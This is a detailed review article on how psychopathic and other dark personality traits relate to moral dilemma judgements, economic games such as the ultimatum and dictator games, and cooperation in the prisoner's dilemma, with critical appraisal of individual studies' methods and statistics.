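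The guilt people expect to feel may be more revealing than their judgements of right and wrong. *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions* mentions a study by Fragkaki and colleagues in which young people with more callous and unemotional traits felt less guilty when they imagined doing something antisocial. Someone can know that an act is wrong and still expect to feel fine afterwards. Johns and Quay wrote in 1962 that psychopathic people "know the words, but not the music". The results for moral judgement and reasoning are compatible with this, but they mainly show that psychopathic people know most of what other people know about right and wrong.

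Researchers know much less about Machiavellianism. Marshall and colleagues pooled results only for psychopathy, although some of the studies they used, including Campbell's, had measured the whole dark triad. Machiavellians might do well on the DIT because knowing which reasons impress other people is useful to them. They might also do badly because they are cynical about principles and say so on an anonymous questionnaire. To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask Machiavellians to rank the reasons twice, once by how convincing they find them and once by how convincing most people would.

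## Dilemmas about sacrificing one to save many

Nearly everyone agrees that hitting a classmate is wrong, so questions about such acts mainly test whether someone knows a common moral rule. Sacrificial dilemmas are harder because more people die if you follow the rule. In the switch case, a runaway train car is about to kill five workmen, and you can save them by flipping a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the car's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people find flipping the switch more acceptable. *The mismeasure of morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) cites an estimate that as many as 90% refuse to push.

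Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a "utilitarian" answer and refusing it a "deontological" one. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The labels describe only people's answers, not their reasons for giving them. Bartels and Pizarro point out that a man who simply liked the idea of pushing someone off a bridge would also give the utilitarian answer.

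Marshall and colleagues describe why researchers expected psychopathic people to give more utilitarian answers. Most people may refuse to push the stranger because they can't bear to harm someone physically, whereas the switch keeps the victim at a distance. Someone who feels little for others should find pushing easier. The pooled correlation of .16 fits this prediction, but the results of individual studies conflict.

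### Students, and who gets saved

Bartels and Pizarro gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas, the Mach-IV and a version of Hare's Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. Students who scored higher on psychopathy (r = .38) or Machiavellianism (r = .35) were more willing to sacrifice someone. Only the minority with high scores leaned towards sacrifice overall.

The two traits correlated .61, but each still predicted students' answers after Bartels and Pizarro controlled for the other. A calculating attitude may influence answers beyond the effect of callousness. Or, since both questionnaires are imprecise, each may measure a different part of the same coldness.

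The correlation of .38 is more than twice the pooled figure, partly because averaging 14 answers reduces noise. For single dilemmas, the correlations with psychopathy averaged .23 and ranged from .06 to .37.

Self-interest may also have contributed. In nine of the 14 dilemmas, the participant is one of the people who would otherwise die. In one, you are the captain of a damaged submarine, and you and the rest of the crew will have enough oxygen only if you shoot an injured man. The table gives the average of Bartels and Pizarro's correlations for each kind of dilemma.

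| Who the sacrifice saves | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|
| The participant and others (nine dilemmas) | .27 | .27 |
| Only others (five dilemmas) | .15 | .09 |

Students with dark traits may thus have chosen the sacrifice partly to save themselves, which seems especially likely for those high in Machiavellianism. However, in most of the nine dilemmas the victim would probably have died anyway, and people with dark traits may just have been quicker to accept that as a justification.

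Bartels and Pizarro criticised psychologists who treat a refusal to sacrifice someone as an error of reasoning. By that standard, the students who made the fewest errors tended to be more callous and manipulative. In *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, Paytas (2014) defends utilitarianism by replying that an answer isn't wrong just because callous people tend to give it. Bartels and Pizarro agree that their results can't show which moral theory is correct.

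### Prisoners with low and high anxiety

In *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2011) tested prisoners and divided the psychopathic ones into low-anxiety and high-anxiety groups. Some researchers think that psychopathic people with low anxiety have an inborn emotional deficit, while those with high anxiety behave badly for other reasons, such as being too emotional. If so, only the low-anxiety group should find it unusually easy to harm someone physically.

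The 24 psychopathic men scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, and the 24 men in the comparison group scored 20 or less. The table shows how often each group said they would carry out the act.

| Group | Indirect harm or rule-breaking | Physically harming one person to save several |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic, low anxiety (12 men) | 73% | 74% |
| Psychopathic, high anxiety (12 men) | 79% | 63% |
| Comparison group (24 men) | 59% | 61% |

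Both psychopathic groups accepted significantly more indirect harm and rule-breaking than the comparison group. But some of these scenarios involve no sacrifice. One is about lying on a tax return to save money, so the result partly reflects a willingness to cheat. As predicted, only the low-anxiety group accepted more physical harm (74% compared with 61%), though the difference was barely significant.

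The evidence that anxiety matters is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two psychopathic groups was not significant. Koenigs and colleagues then compared the eight least anxious psychopathic men, who accepted 79% of the sacrifices, with the eight most anxious, who accepted 60%, and reported a clear difference (p = .01). But their figures match a test that treats the 80 answers from each group as if they came from 80 different people. Answers from the same man tend to be similar, so this test gives a p-value that is too low.

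### "Know right from wrong but don't care"

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, found no such difference. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. All three groups accepted impersonal harms, such as flipping the switch, more often than personal ones, such as pushing the stranger. The groups didn't differ significantly on either kind.

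Koenigs and colleagues attribute this null result to the lower PCL-R threshold of 26. In their own prison study, ten men who scored from 26 to 29 accepted indirect harm exactly as often as the comparison group. This fits their explanation, but ten men are too few to show that a threshold of 30 matters. It's also unclear how psychopathic the Dutch offenders were. Cima and colleagues report an average PCL-R score of 27 with a standard deviation of 8.6, which is impossible if everyone in the group scored between 26 and 40.

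Chance is a simpler explanation for the conflict. A study needs about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .16, and both prison studies had less than a quarter of that number in their main comparisons. The Dutch study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between psychopathic and other offenders. The psychopathic offenders were more accepting of the sacrifice in eight of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, but the answers varied too much to draw a conclusion.

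Like Blair's patients, the offenders may have been trying to look good, as Bartels and Pizarro suggest. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that different parts of psychopathy predict opposing decisions, which could hide a link between the total psychopathy score and those decisions.

The results of Cima and colleagues support the claim that psychopathic offenders can distinguish personal from impersonal harm much as other people do. This claim is narrower than their conclusion that psychopathic people understand right and wrong but don't care. The results count against the view that making the distinction requires normal emotional responses, because the same offenders had shown no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful task, unlike the other two groups. However, some of their other emotions may have been intact.

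The study is weaker evidence of moral knowledge in general. Thoughtful people disagree about the footbridge case, so answering as others do doesn't show that someone knows the right answer. Participants also answered "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it wrong?" *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* distinguishes the two and, according to its title, links psychopathic traits only to choice.

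Cima and colleagues also asked directly about familiar moral matters, such as the importance of keeping a promise or not stealing, and again found no significant difference. But these questions are especially easy to answer in a way that looks good. The researchers inferred from the men's crimes and emotional deficits that the men did not care, and did not measure this in the dilemmas.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers another reason psychopathic people might seem normal on these tasks. Someone can answer a standard dilemma by applying an abstract principle, such as "save the most lives", without thinking about how the victim feels. Questions about frightening or distressing someone might better reveal an emotional deficit.

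### Do these answers express concern for the greater good?

If people sacrifice one person because they care about everyone's welfare, they should show the same concern elsewhere. Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested this in four studies, reported in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2014).

In the first study, 194 Americans answered four dilemmas about direct physical harm and then rated business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. If people give utilitarian answers out of concern for the greater good, they should judge such misconduct more strictly. If they give them only because they have a weak aversion to physical harm, their answers should be unrelated to their ratings of misconduct. If they give them out of a broader disregard for morality, they should be more lenient.

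People who endorsed sacrificing one to save many were also more lenient about business misconduct (a correlation of .25). They scored higher on the selfish and manipulative half of the LSRP, a psychopathy questionnaire (.29), and those scores correlated much more strongly with leniency (.58). After controlling for psychopathy, leniency was no longer linked to people's yes-or-no answers to the dilemmas, but it was still weakly linked to how wrong they considered the sacrifice.

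Empathic concern predicted utilitarian answers less well than psychopathy did. Its correlation with them was −.14 and just missed significance. When Kahane and colleagues analyzed both traits together, only psychopathy predicted how wrong people considered the sacrifice. This suggests that selfishness matters more than weak sympathy, but the two scales overlap, so the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects.

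In the second study, people who gave more utilitarian answers agreed more with egoism, identified less with humanity as a whole and gave less money to charity. The last two studies found no link between utilitarian answers and the belief that we should help distant strangers or sacrifice ourselves for others, even after controlling for antisocial tendencies. These findings concern ordinary people's answers to a few extreme cases, and a committed utilitarian might give the same answers for better reasons.

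### Caring more about five people or less about one

Someone who would push the stranger in the footbridge case may care more than others about the five or less about the stranger, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Process dissociation separates these possibilities by presenting two versions of each dilemma. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (Conway, Dawtry and colleagues, 2024) describes a firefighter who can help five people escape by smashing a wall, but doing so will trap and kill a sixth. In the "incongruent" version, the five would otherwise die, so the consequences favour smashing the wall but the rule against killing forbids it. In the "congruent" version, the five would otherwise only be injured, so the consequences and the rule both count against smashing it.

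The method assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harm with probability D and otherwise accept it. In a congruent case, the consequences favor rejecting the harm, so the person rejects it with probability U + (1 − U) × D. In an incongruent case, the consequences favor accepting the harm, so the probability of rejection is (1 − U) × D. U is therefore the rejection rate in congruent cases minus the rate in incongruent cases, and D is the incongruent rate divided by (1 − U).

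Here are two invented people:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects harm in congruent cases | 90% | 60% |
| Rejects harm in incongruent cases | 50% | 40% |
| U (sensitivity to consequences) | .90 − .50 = .40 | .60 − .40 = .20 |
| D (rejection of harm) | .50 ÷ .60 = .83 | .40 ÷ .80 = .50 |

Ordinary sacrificial dilemmas are usually incongruent, so B would seem more utilitarian than A, accepting 60% of sacrifices compared with A's 50%. But B responds less than A to both the harm to the victim and the benefit to others. B would also accept 40% of sacrifices in the congruent cases, where the benefit is too small to justify them, while A would accept only 10%.

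According to Conway and colleagues, earlier studies show that people with psychopathic and similar traits tend to resemble B, with lower scores on both U and D. People who consider being moral an important part of who they are tend to score higher on both. In Conway and colleagues' own studies, people who believe the world is just also had lower U scores and somewhat lower D scores, but these links disappeared when the researchers controlled for what just-world beliefs share with psychopathy.

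Other results are consistent for D but not for U. In *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, a study of 869 people in China, psychopathy correlated at −.15 with D and −.02 with U. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* even reports that students with more impulsive and antisocial traits paid more attention to consequences. The most consistent finding is therefore that psychopathic people are less inclined to reject harm.

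Weak sympathy for the victim could explain this. In one of Conway and colleagues' studies, D was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower when the person who would die had deliberately endangered the others, for example by starting a fire for fun. U did not change significantly. People who felt more sympathy for the victim also had higher D scores. But someone can think an arsonist deserves less protection without feeling less sympathy for him, so D doesn't measure sympathy alone.

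### Ignoring rules or being quick to act

A high D score might also come from a dislike of getting involved, because rejecting the harm always means doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which is meant to solve this problem by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. The model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

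In one example, a hospital director is treating a student with a contagious virus. In two of the four versions, he could stop the virus from spreading by giving her a medication whose side effects would kill her, which would violate a norm against killing. In the other two, she will die unless he lets her leave quarantine for treatment at home, so refusing would violate a norm of saving patients. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which changes whether acting would do more good than harm.

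The model assumes that people follow the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I. The table compares two invented people who both have a C of .20 and an I of .50 but have different values of N.

| Possible action | Acts if N = .50 | Acts if N = .25 |
|---|---|---|
| Give fatal medication to stop a deadly virus | 40% | 50% |
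| Give fatal medication to stop stomach cramps | 20% | 30% |
| Save the student but risk spreading stomach cramps | 80% | 70% |
| Save the student but risk spreading a deadly virus | 60% | 50% |

Both people care equally about consequences, but the one with the lower N is more willing to kill the student to stop a deadly virus, which looks utilitarian. That person is also more willing to kill her to prevent stomach cramps and less willing to save her life.

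Real results for psychopathy resemble this example. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people by Luke, Neumann and Gawronski, measured all four facets. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, but psychopathy had no reliable relationship with sensitivity to consequences or with a preference for inaction. The interpersonal and affective facets were each linked to lower sensitivity to norms after accounting for the other facets. The abstract reports no such link for the lifestyle or antisocial facets.

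The Chinese study found the same pattern when it compared people high and low in psychopathy. *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study of 702 Polish people by Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Zuzanna Farny, who used several psychopathy questionnaires. People who scored higher on any of them were less sensitive to norms. People higher in fearless dominance, which resembles boldness, paid more attention to consequences, but no other trait was related to this. Unlike the other two studies, this one also found that people higher in most psychopathic traits were more inclined to act.

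The disagreement about inaction is unsurprising because the model measures that preference poorly. When people retook the test a month later, their inaction scores correlated only .41 with their first ones, compared with .84 for norms. The finding about norms is firmer, and its unique link with the affective facet fits the idea that weak empathy contributes to it. But the interpersonal facet, which covers charm, lying and manipulation, also had a unique link. Someone may ignore a norm against killing because he doesn't mind the victim's suffering or because he thinks rules don't apply to him.

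### Judging someone who kills by accident

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, tested reactions to a victim's suffering more directly by asking about harm that nobody intended. In one of their 48 stories, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and her friend dies. In another version, the container is labelled "toxic" and Grace thinks she is poisoning her friend, but the powder is sugar. Two other kinds of story covered intentional harm and harmless acts. Prisoners rated each act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

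| Type of act | Psychopathic prisoners (20) | Comparison group (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Attempted harm | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Harmless act | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The groups differed only on accidents, which the psychopathic prisoners judged more acceptable. Young and colleagues argue that most people who read about Grace know she meant no harm but still blame her a little because her friend's death upsets them. A psychopathic person is less upset by the death and so judges mainly by her intention. On this view, weak empathy changes moral judgement itself, contrary to the claim that psychopathic people judge normally and just don't care.

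The less empathic answer may be the fairer one here, because Grace had no reason to doubt the label and many people would say on reflection that she did nothing wrong.

The averages also raise a problem for this explanation. If the psychopathic men cared less about a victim's death, then when someone meant to kill, whether the victim died should have affected their ratings less than it affected the comparison group's. But the psychopathic men rated attempted harm 1.03 points more acceptable than intentional harm, and the comparison group's difference was almost the same, at 1.01. Perhaps an evil intention already gives people enough reason to condemn an act, so that their feelings about the victim matter mainly when the intention is innocent, but Young and colleagues did not test this.

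The difference on accidents was also only borderline significant (p = .05), though it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories. This study and Koenigs and colleagues' both drew on 64 inmates of the same Wisconsin prison, so they may have included some of the same men and may not be independent. When Young and colleagues added the men with intermediate PCL-R scores, the interpersonal and affective traits (Factor 1) predicted leniency no better than the impulsive and antisocial ones (Factor 2), although an explanation based on empathy suggests that Factor 1 should predict it better.

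## Dividing money: ultimatum and dictator games

A callous person can easily give the right answer to a moral dilemma when no money is at stake. In games played for money, a player's choice can cost them a small sum. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum with a stranger. If the recipient accepts, both get what the proposer suggested, and if the recipient rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the first player alone decides how to divide the money.

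Most people don't play the ultimatum and dictator games as if they cared only about money. If they did, a recipient offered 2 units out of 10 would accept, because 2 is better than nothing. A proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible, and a dictator would give nothing. According to earlier research described in *Theory of Mind and General Intelligence in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Lang, DeAngelo and Bongard, 2018), dictators give away about 28% of the sum on average, while proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40%. Low offers are risky, since recipients reject about half of those below 20–30%.

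### What it means to accept 2 units

People who accept 2 units out of 10 can have very different attitudes to fairness. One may be annoyed by the offer but calculate that rejecting it would only make her poorer. Another may not care about fairness, and so have no annoyance to overcome. A third may need the money, and a fourth may be forgiving and not want to deprive the proposer of his 8 units.

Researchers have therefore described the same choice differently. Osumi and Ohira (2010), in *The positive side of psychopathy*, call accepting an unfair offer rational. Hilbig and Thielmann (2025) count it as prosocial, because it leaves the other player better off. Rejection is also ambiguous, because it costs the recipient 2 units and the proposer 8. It could come from a principled objection to unfairness, anger at being cheated, or pleasure in hurting someone.

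### Calm students and angry prisoners

Osumi and Ohira expected psychopathic people to accept more unfair offers, because anger drives people to reject them and psychopathic people supposedly feel less of it. They screened 700 Japanese students with the LSRP and selected 12 who scored high on the half that measures selfishness and manipulativeness and 16 who scored low on it. Each student received 30 offers to divide 1,000 yen, which the researchers had made up but presented as coming from 30 different people. Fifteen were equal splits, and the other fifteen gave the student only 100 to 300 yen.

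The high scorers accepted 43.8% of the unfair offers, compared with 25.0% for the low scorers. Whether students had to wait half a second or eight seconds before answering made no significant difference, so the high scorers don't seem to have accepted more simply because they answered hastily or had time to calm down. The low scorers also sweated more after unfair offers than after fair ones, while the high scorers did not. Osumi and Ohira conclude that psychopathic people are insensitive to unfairness.

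The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the choices. The groups' responses to unfairness did not differ significantly by the usual standard (p = .07), although the paper calls the difference significant. Skin conductance measures arousal, not anger specifically. The high scorers also still rejected more than half of the unfair offers, which someone indifferent to fairness would have no reason to do.

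The students were not very psychopathic either. The high group averaged about 42 on a scale from 16 to 64, close to its midpoint of 40. The students also had little to lose, because they received only 10% of their winnings, so rejecting an offer of 200 yen cost them 20 yen.

Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, found nearly the opposite in a Wisconsin prison, where 47 inmates played both games. Psychopathic men with low anxiety accepted fewer unfair offers than non-psychopathic men did and gave less as dictators. Psychopathic men with high anxiety did not show this pattern. According to UW–Madison, the prisoners played for a chance to win money they could spend on things like shampoo and food at the prison store. Their need gave them a reason to accept unfair offers, which makes the low-anxiety men's rejections more surprising.

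### Three explanations for the conflict

One possible explanation is that prisoners differ from students in ways unrelated to empathy. In a prison, for example, a man who accepts a bad deal may invite worse ones, so he may learn to refuse on principle even when nobody will find out. But prison life alone can't explain why the low-anxiety psychopathic men rejected more offers than the non-psychopathic prisoners, who lived in the same place.

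The two studies also selected for different traits. Osumi and Ohira's groups differed in selfishness and manipulation but had similar scores for impulsivity. A prisoner can't get a high PCL-R total without Factor 2 traits such as impulsivity and poor behavioural controls, which might make him more likely to reject an insulting offer. Impulsivity was not significantly related to acceptance among the students, but a sample of 28 selected for a different trait is poorly suited to detecting such a link.

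Dividing the prisoners by anxiety makes the conflict more puzzling. Low anxiety is supposed to mark the people whose emotional deficit is inborn, so we would expect them to react most calmly to a bad offer. Koenigs suggests instead that psychopathic people are "quick to anger". This is possible if their deficit is mainly in fear and in feeling for others, so that they can still get angry when someone cheats them. Anxiety may also be the wrong way to divide the prisoners. *Exploring the triarchic conceptualisation of psychopathic traits in relation to economic decision-making* (Hector, 2018) cites critics who say that low fear is more typical of psychopathy than low anxiety.

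Chance could also account for much of the disagreement. A comparison of 12 students with 16 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, far larger than most in this field. The 47 prisoners included at least three groups, so the low-anxiety psychopathic group was probably small too. When such small studies find a significant difference, they tend to overestimate its size.

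Later studies have not settled the matter. Hector cites another study in which students with more psychopathic traits rejected fewer unfair offers, and a study of 446 Japanese adults in which psychopathic people behaved more like the purely self-interested player of economic theory. Vieira and colleagues found that people high in psychopathy had more vmPFC activity than low scorers when they accepted unfair offers. Two recipients can thus accept the same offer with different brain activity, and perhaps for different reasons.

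The largest synthesis, by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), pooled 770 studies of personality in six economic games. According to Hilbig and Thielmann, it found that people with more dark traits behaved slightly more selfishly across the games (correlations of −.11 to −.18), but that no dark trait predicted whether recipients accepted unfair offers. This null result makes sense if callous people are both greedier and more vengeful, because greed is a reason to accept 2 units, vengefulness is a reason to reject them, and the two could cancel out.

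### When revenge is free

Hilbig and Thielmann tried to separate these motives in ten online studies with 10,474 participants. Everyone filled in a 70-item questionnaire on the D factor, the proposed common core of the dark traits, and a shorter one on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism. Each person then imagined playing one of eight games with a stranger.

In the ultimatum game, proposers had €40 and could offer either an equal split or €8, keeping €32. Recipients decided whether to accept an offer of €8. About 81% of proposers chose the equal split, and 81% of recipients accepted the unfair offer. Proposers high in D were less likely to split the money equally, and recipients high in D were less likely to accept the €8.

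*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) uses these results as a benchmark for language models and reports both effects as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio here is the number by which the odds are multiplied for each standard deviation increase in D. It was 0.51 for offering an equal split and 0.40 for accepting the unfair offer, so both choices became less likely as D rose. The table shows what this would mean if people with an average D score made each choice 81% of the time.

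| D score | Offers an equal split | Accepts €8 out of €40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81% | 81% |
| One standard deviation above average | 69% | 63% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 53% | 40% |

Ferraz and colleagues' analysis and Hilbig and Thielmann's paper both show that people high in D were less willing to accept the unfair offer. The introduction to Ferraz and colleagues' paper mistakenly says they were more willing.

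Hilbig and Thielmann also used an "uncostly retaliation" game, in which the recipient keeps his own share whatever he does. The proposer has taken €30 and left him €10. The recipient can reduce the proposer's €30 without gaining or losing anything himself, so greed gives him no reason to hold back. An angry recipient who would have accepted €8 because he wanted the money can now punish the proposer, while one who is indifferent to fairness has no reason to.

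In the first version, 71% of people left the proposer's money alone and 16% took away €20. Since taking €20 leaves both players with €10, some of that 16% may have wanted equality more than revenge. In the second version, equality was not possible, because the recipient could only take all of the proposer's money or none of it. People high in D took money away more often in both versions, which counts against the idea that they don't mind being treated unfairly.

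People high in D also behaved more selfishly in the dictator game, where participants imagined having €30 while a stranger had €10, and could make the amounts equal by giving away €10. In the "faith" game, participants could take a sure €20 or rely on a stranger to divide €60, and people high in D were less inclined to rely on the stranger. They were also less cooperative in three other games.

Higher scores on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism each predicted less prosocial choices in every game, including lower acceptance of the unfair offer in the ultimatum game. But once Hilbig and Thielmann controlled for D, these links and those for narcissism disappeared in 36 of 40 tests. Three of the four exceptions were for Machiavellianism, including one in the faith game, which fits the cynicism about other people that is part of the trait. D still predicted choices in every game after they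 controlled for each trait. So what psychopathy and Machiavellianism share seems to matter more in these games than their differences.

### Free choices and forgiving questionnaires

These studies are far larger than the earlier ones, but nobody won or lost any money. That matters most for recipients. Rejecting an imaginary €8 costs nothing, so a vengeful person has little reason to accept it, even if they are greedy. The hypothetical ultimatum game may therefore be a second test of free revenge. Osumi and Ohira's students played for real money, but 20 yen is hardly enough to show what callous people would do if revenge were expensive. Hilbig and Thielmann acknowledge that dark traits have stronger effects in imaginary games than in paid ones.

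The findings about revenge are also partly true by definition, because disagreeing with the statement "I tend to forgive the wrongs I have suffered" raises a person's D score. Finally, the participants came from a website where people test their dark personality traits. Some may have enjoyed pretending to be worse than they are, which would strengthen the correlation between their questionnaire answers and their choices.

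### Giving when nobody can refuse

Dictator giving is easier to interpret than acceptance of an ultimatum offer, since a dictator who gives money always ends up poorer. He may still give because he wants to look good. The ultimatum proposer has a further reason to be generous, because he gets nothing if the recipient rejects his offer. If callous people give less only because they don't care about the recipient, callousness should be more closely related to dictator giving than to ultimatum offers.

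Hector's results fit this prediction. The 88 participants, mostly university students, played in groups of four with imaginary sums of £10, and whoever accumulated the most won a small prize. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less as dictators (a correlation of −.34). Their ultimatum offers were only slightly lower, and that correlation (−.12) was not significant. Anxiety did not predict giving in either game. But the difference between the two correlations could be partly due to chance. Ultimatum offers also varied less, which makes a correlation harder to find.

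Players in this study's dictator game knew in advance that recipients could find out who had decided their share. The more psychopathic students still gave less, perhaps because they cared less about what the others thought of them. Someone could therefore give little out of a lack of concern for the recipient, a lack of shame, or both.

Sousa's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Psychopathy and the Ultimatum Game*, found the opposite for ultimatum offers. Sousa paid 315 online workers 20 cents each to fill in the LSRP and decide how to split a dollar. People with low psychopathy scores offered 42% on average, middle scorers 54% and high scorers 64%. (Sousa also defines an offer as a ratio between the two shares, but his discussion treats .5 as an equal split.) He suggests that psychopathic people make fair offers because they expect recipients to reject unfair ones.

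Fear of rejection is unlikely to explain an average offer of 64 cents. Recipients rarely reject an equal split, so a selfish proposer has no reason to offer more than 50 cents. Careless answers are a more likely explanation. Sousa's averages imply that he scored each of the 26 LSRP statements from 0 to 3, and agreement raises the score on 19 of them. Someone who answered "slightly agree" to every statement would score 45, well above the sample's average of 37, and might choose an offer just as carelessly. Sousa checked that people understood the rules, but he doesn't report whether he removed inattentive workers. His thesis is therefore weak evidence that psychopathic people are generous proposers.

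### Reading eyes and calculating offers

Lang and colleagues tested ability instead of dark traits. They gave 140 American students the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and a 50-question intelligence test at least a week before the students played the games for $10. Each game had 70 students in the deciding role. Dictators gave $3.40 on average, and proposers in the ultimatum game offered $3.89.

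Students who scored higher on the Eyes Test gave more as dictators. Those who gave nothing or $1 got about 25 of the 36 photographs right, compared with about 28 for those who gave $5. The link remained significant after Lang and colleagues controlled for intelligence, gender, field of study and attitudes to risk. But Eyes Test scores were not significantly related to ultimatum offers.

This suggests that cognitive empathy is linked to generosity when giving is voluntary, but it does not show that understanding someone's feelings makes people generous. Students who care about others may have had more practice in reading their feelings, or may have tried harder on the test. Lang and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the generous students shared other people's feelings or only understood them.

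Intelligence, by contrast, had no significant link with dictator giving, but more intelligent students made somewhat lower ultimatum offers. Lang and colleagues suggest that these students were better at working out the lowest offer a recipient would accept, though the results only partly support this.

| Offer | Proposers | Accepted | Proposer's average earnings | Average intelligence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
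| $0 | 2 | 0 | $0 | 35.5 |
| $1 | 4 | 2 | $4.50 | 36.3 |
| $2 | 3 | 1 | $2.67 | 39.3 |
| $3 | 13 | 7 | $3.77 | 37.9 |
| $4 | 18 | 18 | $6.00 | 35.4 |
| $5 | 29 | 29 | $5.00 | 32.8 |
| More than $5 | 1 | 1 | $4.00 | 35.0 |

The best offer was $4. Those who made it scored higher on average than those who offered $5, as the explanation predicts. But the highest scorers offered $2 or $3 and would have earned more by splitting the money equally. They may have assumed that recipients were as calculating as they were. The link between intelligence and lower offers was also no longer significant after Lang and colleagues controlled for Eyes Test scores, field of study and attitudes to uncertainty. This link is weak evidence that clever people exploit others more, let alone that clever callous people do, since the study did not measure callousness.

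### Minding unfairness only when it hurts you

Someone who objects to being offered 2 units, but offers 2 units himself when he is the proposer, is sensitive to unfairness towards himself and not towards others. The low-anxiety prisoners come closest to this description, because the same men rejected more unfair offers and gave less as dictators. Hilbig and Thielmann found both tendencies in people high in D, but each person played only one game, so their results don't directly show that the same people have both.

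The results from Osumi and Ohira's students suggest a different conclusion. If the students were insensitive to unfairness, they would be as calm when accepting unfair offers as when making them. But they were not asked to make offers, so the study could not test this.

Some people therefore probably have one kind of sensitivity without much of the other, though the evidence is firmer for D in imaginary games than for psychopathy when money is at stake. Resenting a bad offer takes no empathy, because the recipient feels the loss himself. But to see why he shouldn't make the same offer to a stranger, he has to give weight to a loss he won't feel, or to a rule that applies to both of them. His anger may not be about fairness, either. A man who rejects 2 units because he wanted 8 is angry about losing, and would be just as annoyed by an equal split.

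A better test would have the same people play both roles for sums that matter to them, and include offers that are unfair in their favour. It could also let them spend money to punish someone who had cheated a third person. This would help distinguish people with a general sense of fairness, who should sometimes punish the cheat, from people who only resent their own losses, who should keep their money.

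## Cooperation, trust and the threat of punishment

Dividing a sum of money takes one or two moves, but people who work or trade together must repeatedly decide whether to do their part, and the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Psychologists study such decisions with the prisoner's dilemma. In *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Testori, Harris and colleagues asked participants to imagine owning one of two competing electronics shops and to choose between a standard price and a sale price. The table gives the profits.

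| | Other shop keeps the standard price | Other shop cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| You keep the standard price | 30% each | you 10%, other shop 40% |
| You cut your price | you 40%, other shop 10% | 20% each |

You make 10 percentage points more by cutting your price, whatever the other shop does. But if both owners cut their prices, each makes 20% instead of 30%. Researchers call keeping the standard price "cooperating" and cutting it "defecting".

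A selfish owner will defect if the two meet only once, but may cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose the other owner plays "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying your previous move. Over ten rounds, you make 300 points if you always cooperate and 220 if you always defect (40 once, then 20 nine times). A selfish person with some foresight would therefore cooperate until near the end. Cooperation in a repeated game may show patience more than concern for the other player, so one-off games are a better test of concern.

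### Students and prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma

Contrary to researchers' expectations, the first results, from a 1976 study by Widom, showed that men with high psychopathy scores were no more likely to defect than men with low scores (described in Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth, 2019, *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*).

Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned 15 men and 15 women from a university while they played 20 rounds with each of two partners. The participants had met the partners, but a computer made the partners' choices. It always cooperated after the participant cooperated, and retaliated against 67% of defections. The abstract reports that people with higher psychopathy scores, particularly men, defected more often, but the detailed results show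 no significant correlation in the whole sample. Men with higher LSRP scores cooperated less, and there was no such link among women.

With 15 men, a correlation has to be stronger than about .51 to be significant, so this study probably overestimates the link. A significant result for men and a null result for women don't show that the sexes differ, especially in groups this small.

Rilling and colleagues also found that when a partner did not return their cooperation, people with higher psychopathy scores had less activity in the amygdala. They suggest that cooperation comes naturally to low scorers, while high scorers have to make an effort to cooperate. But the computer partner defected only after the participant had just defected, so no participant was an innocent victim. High scorers also had their cooperation go unreturned more often and may have become used to it.

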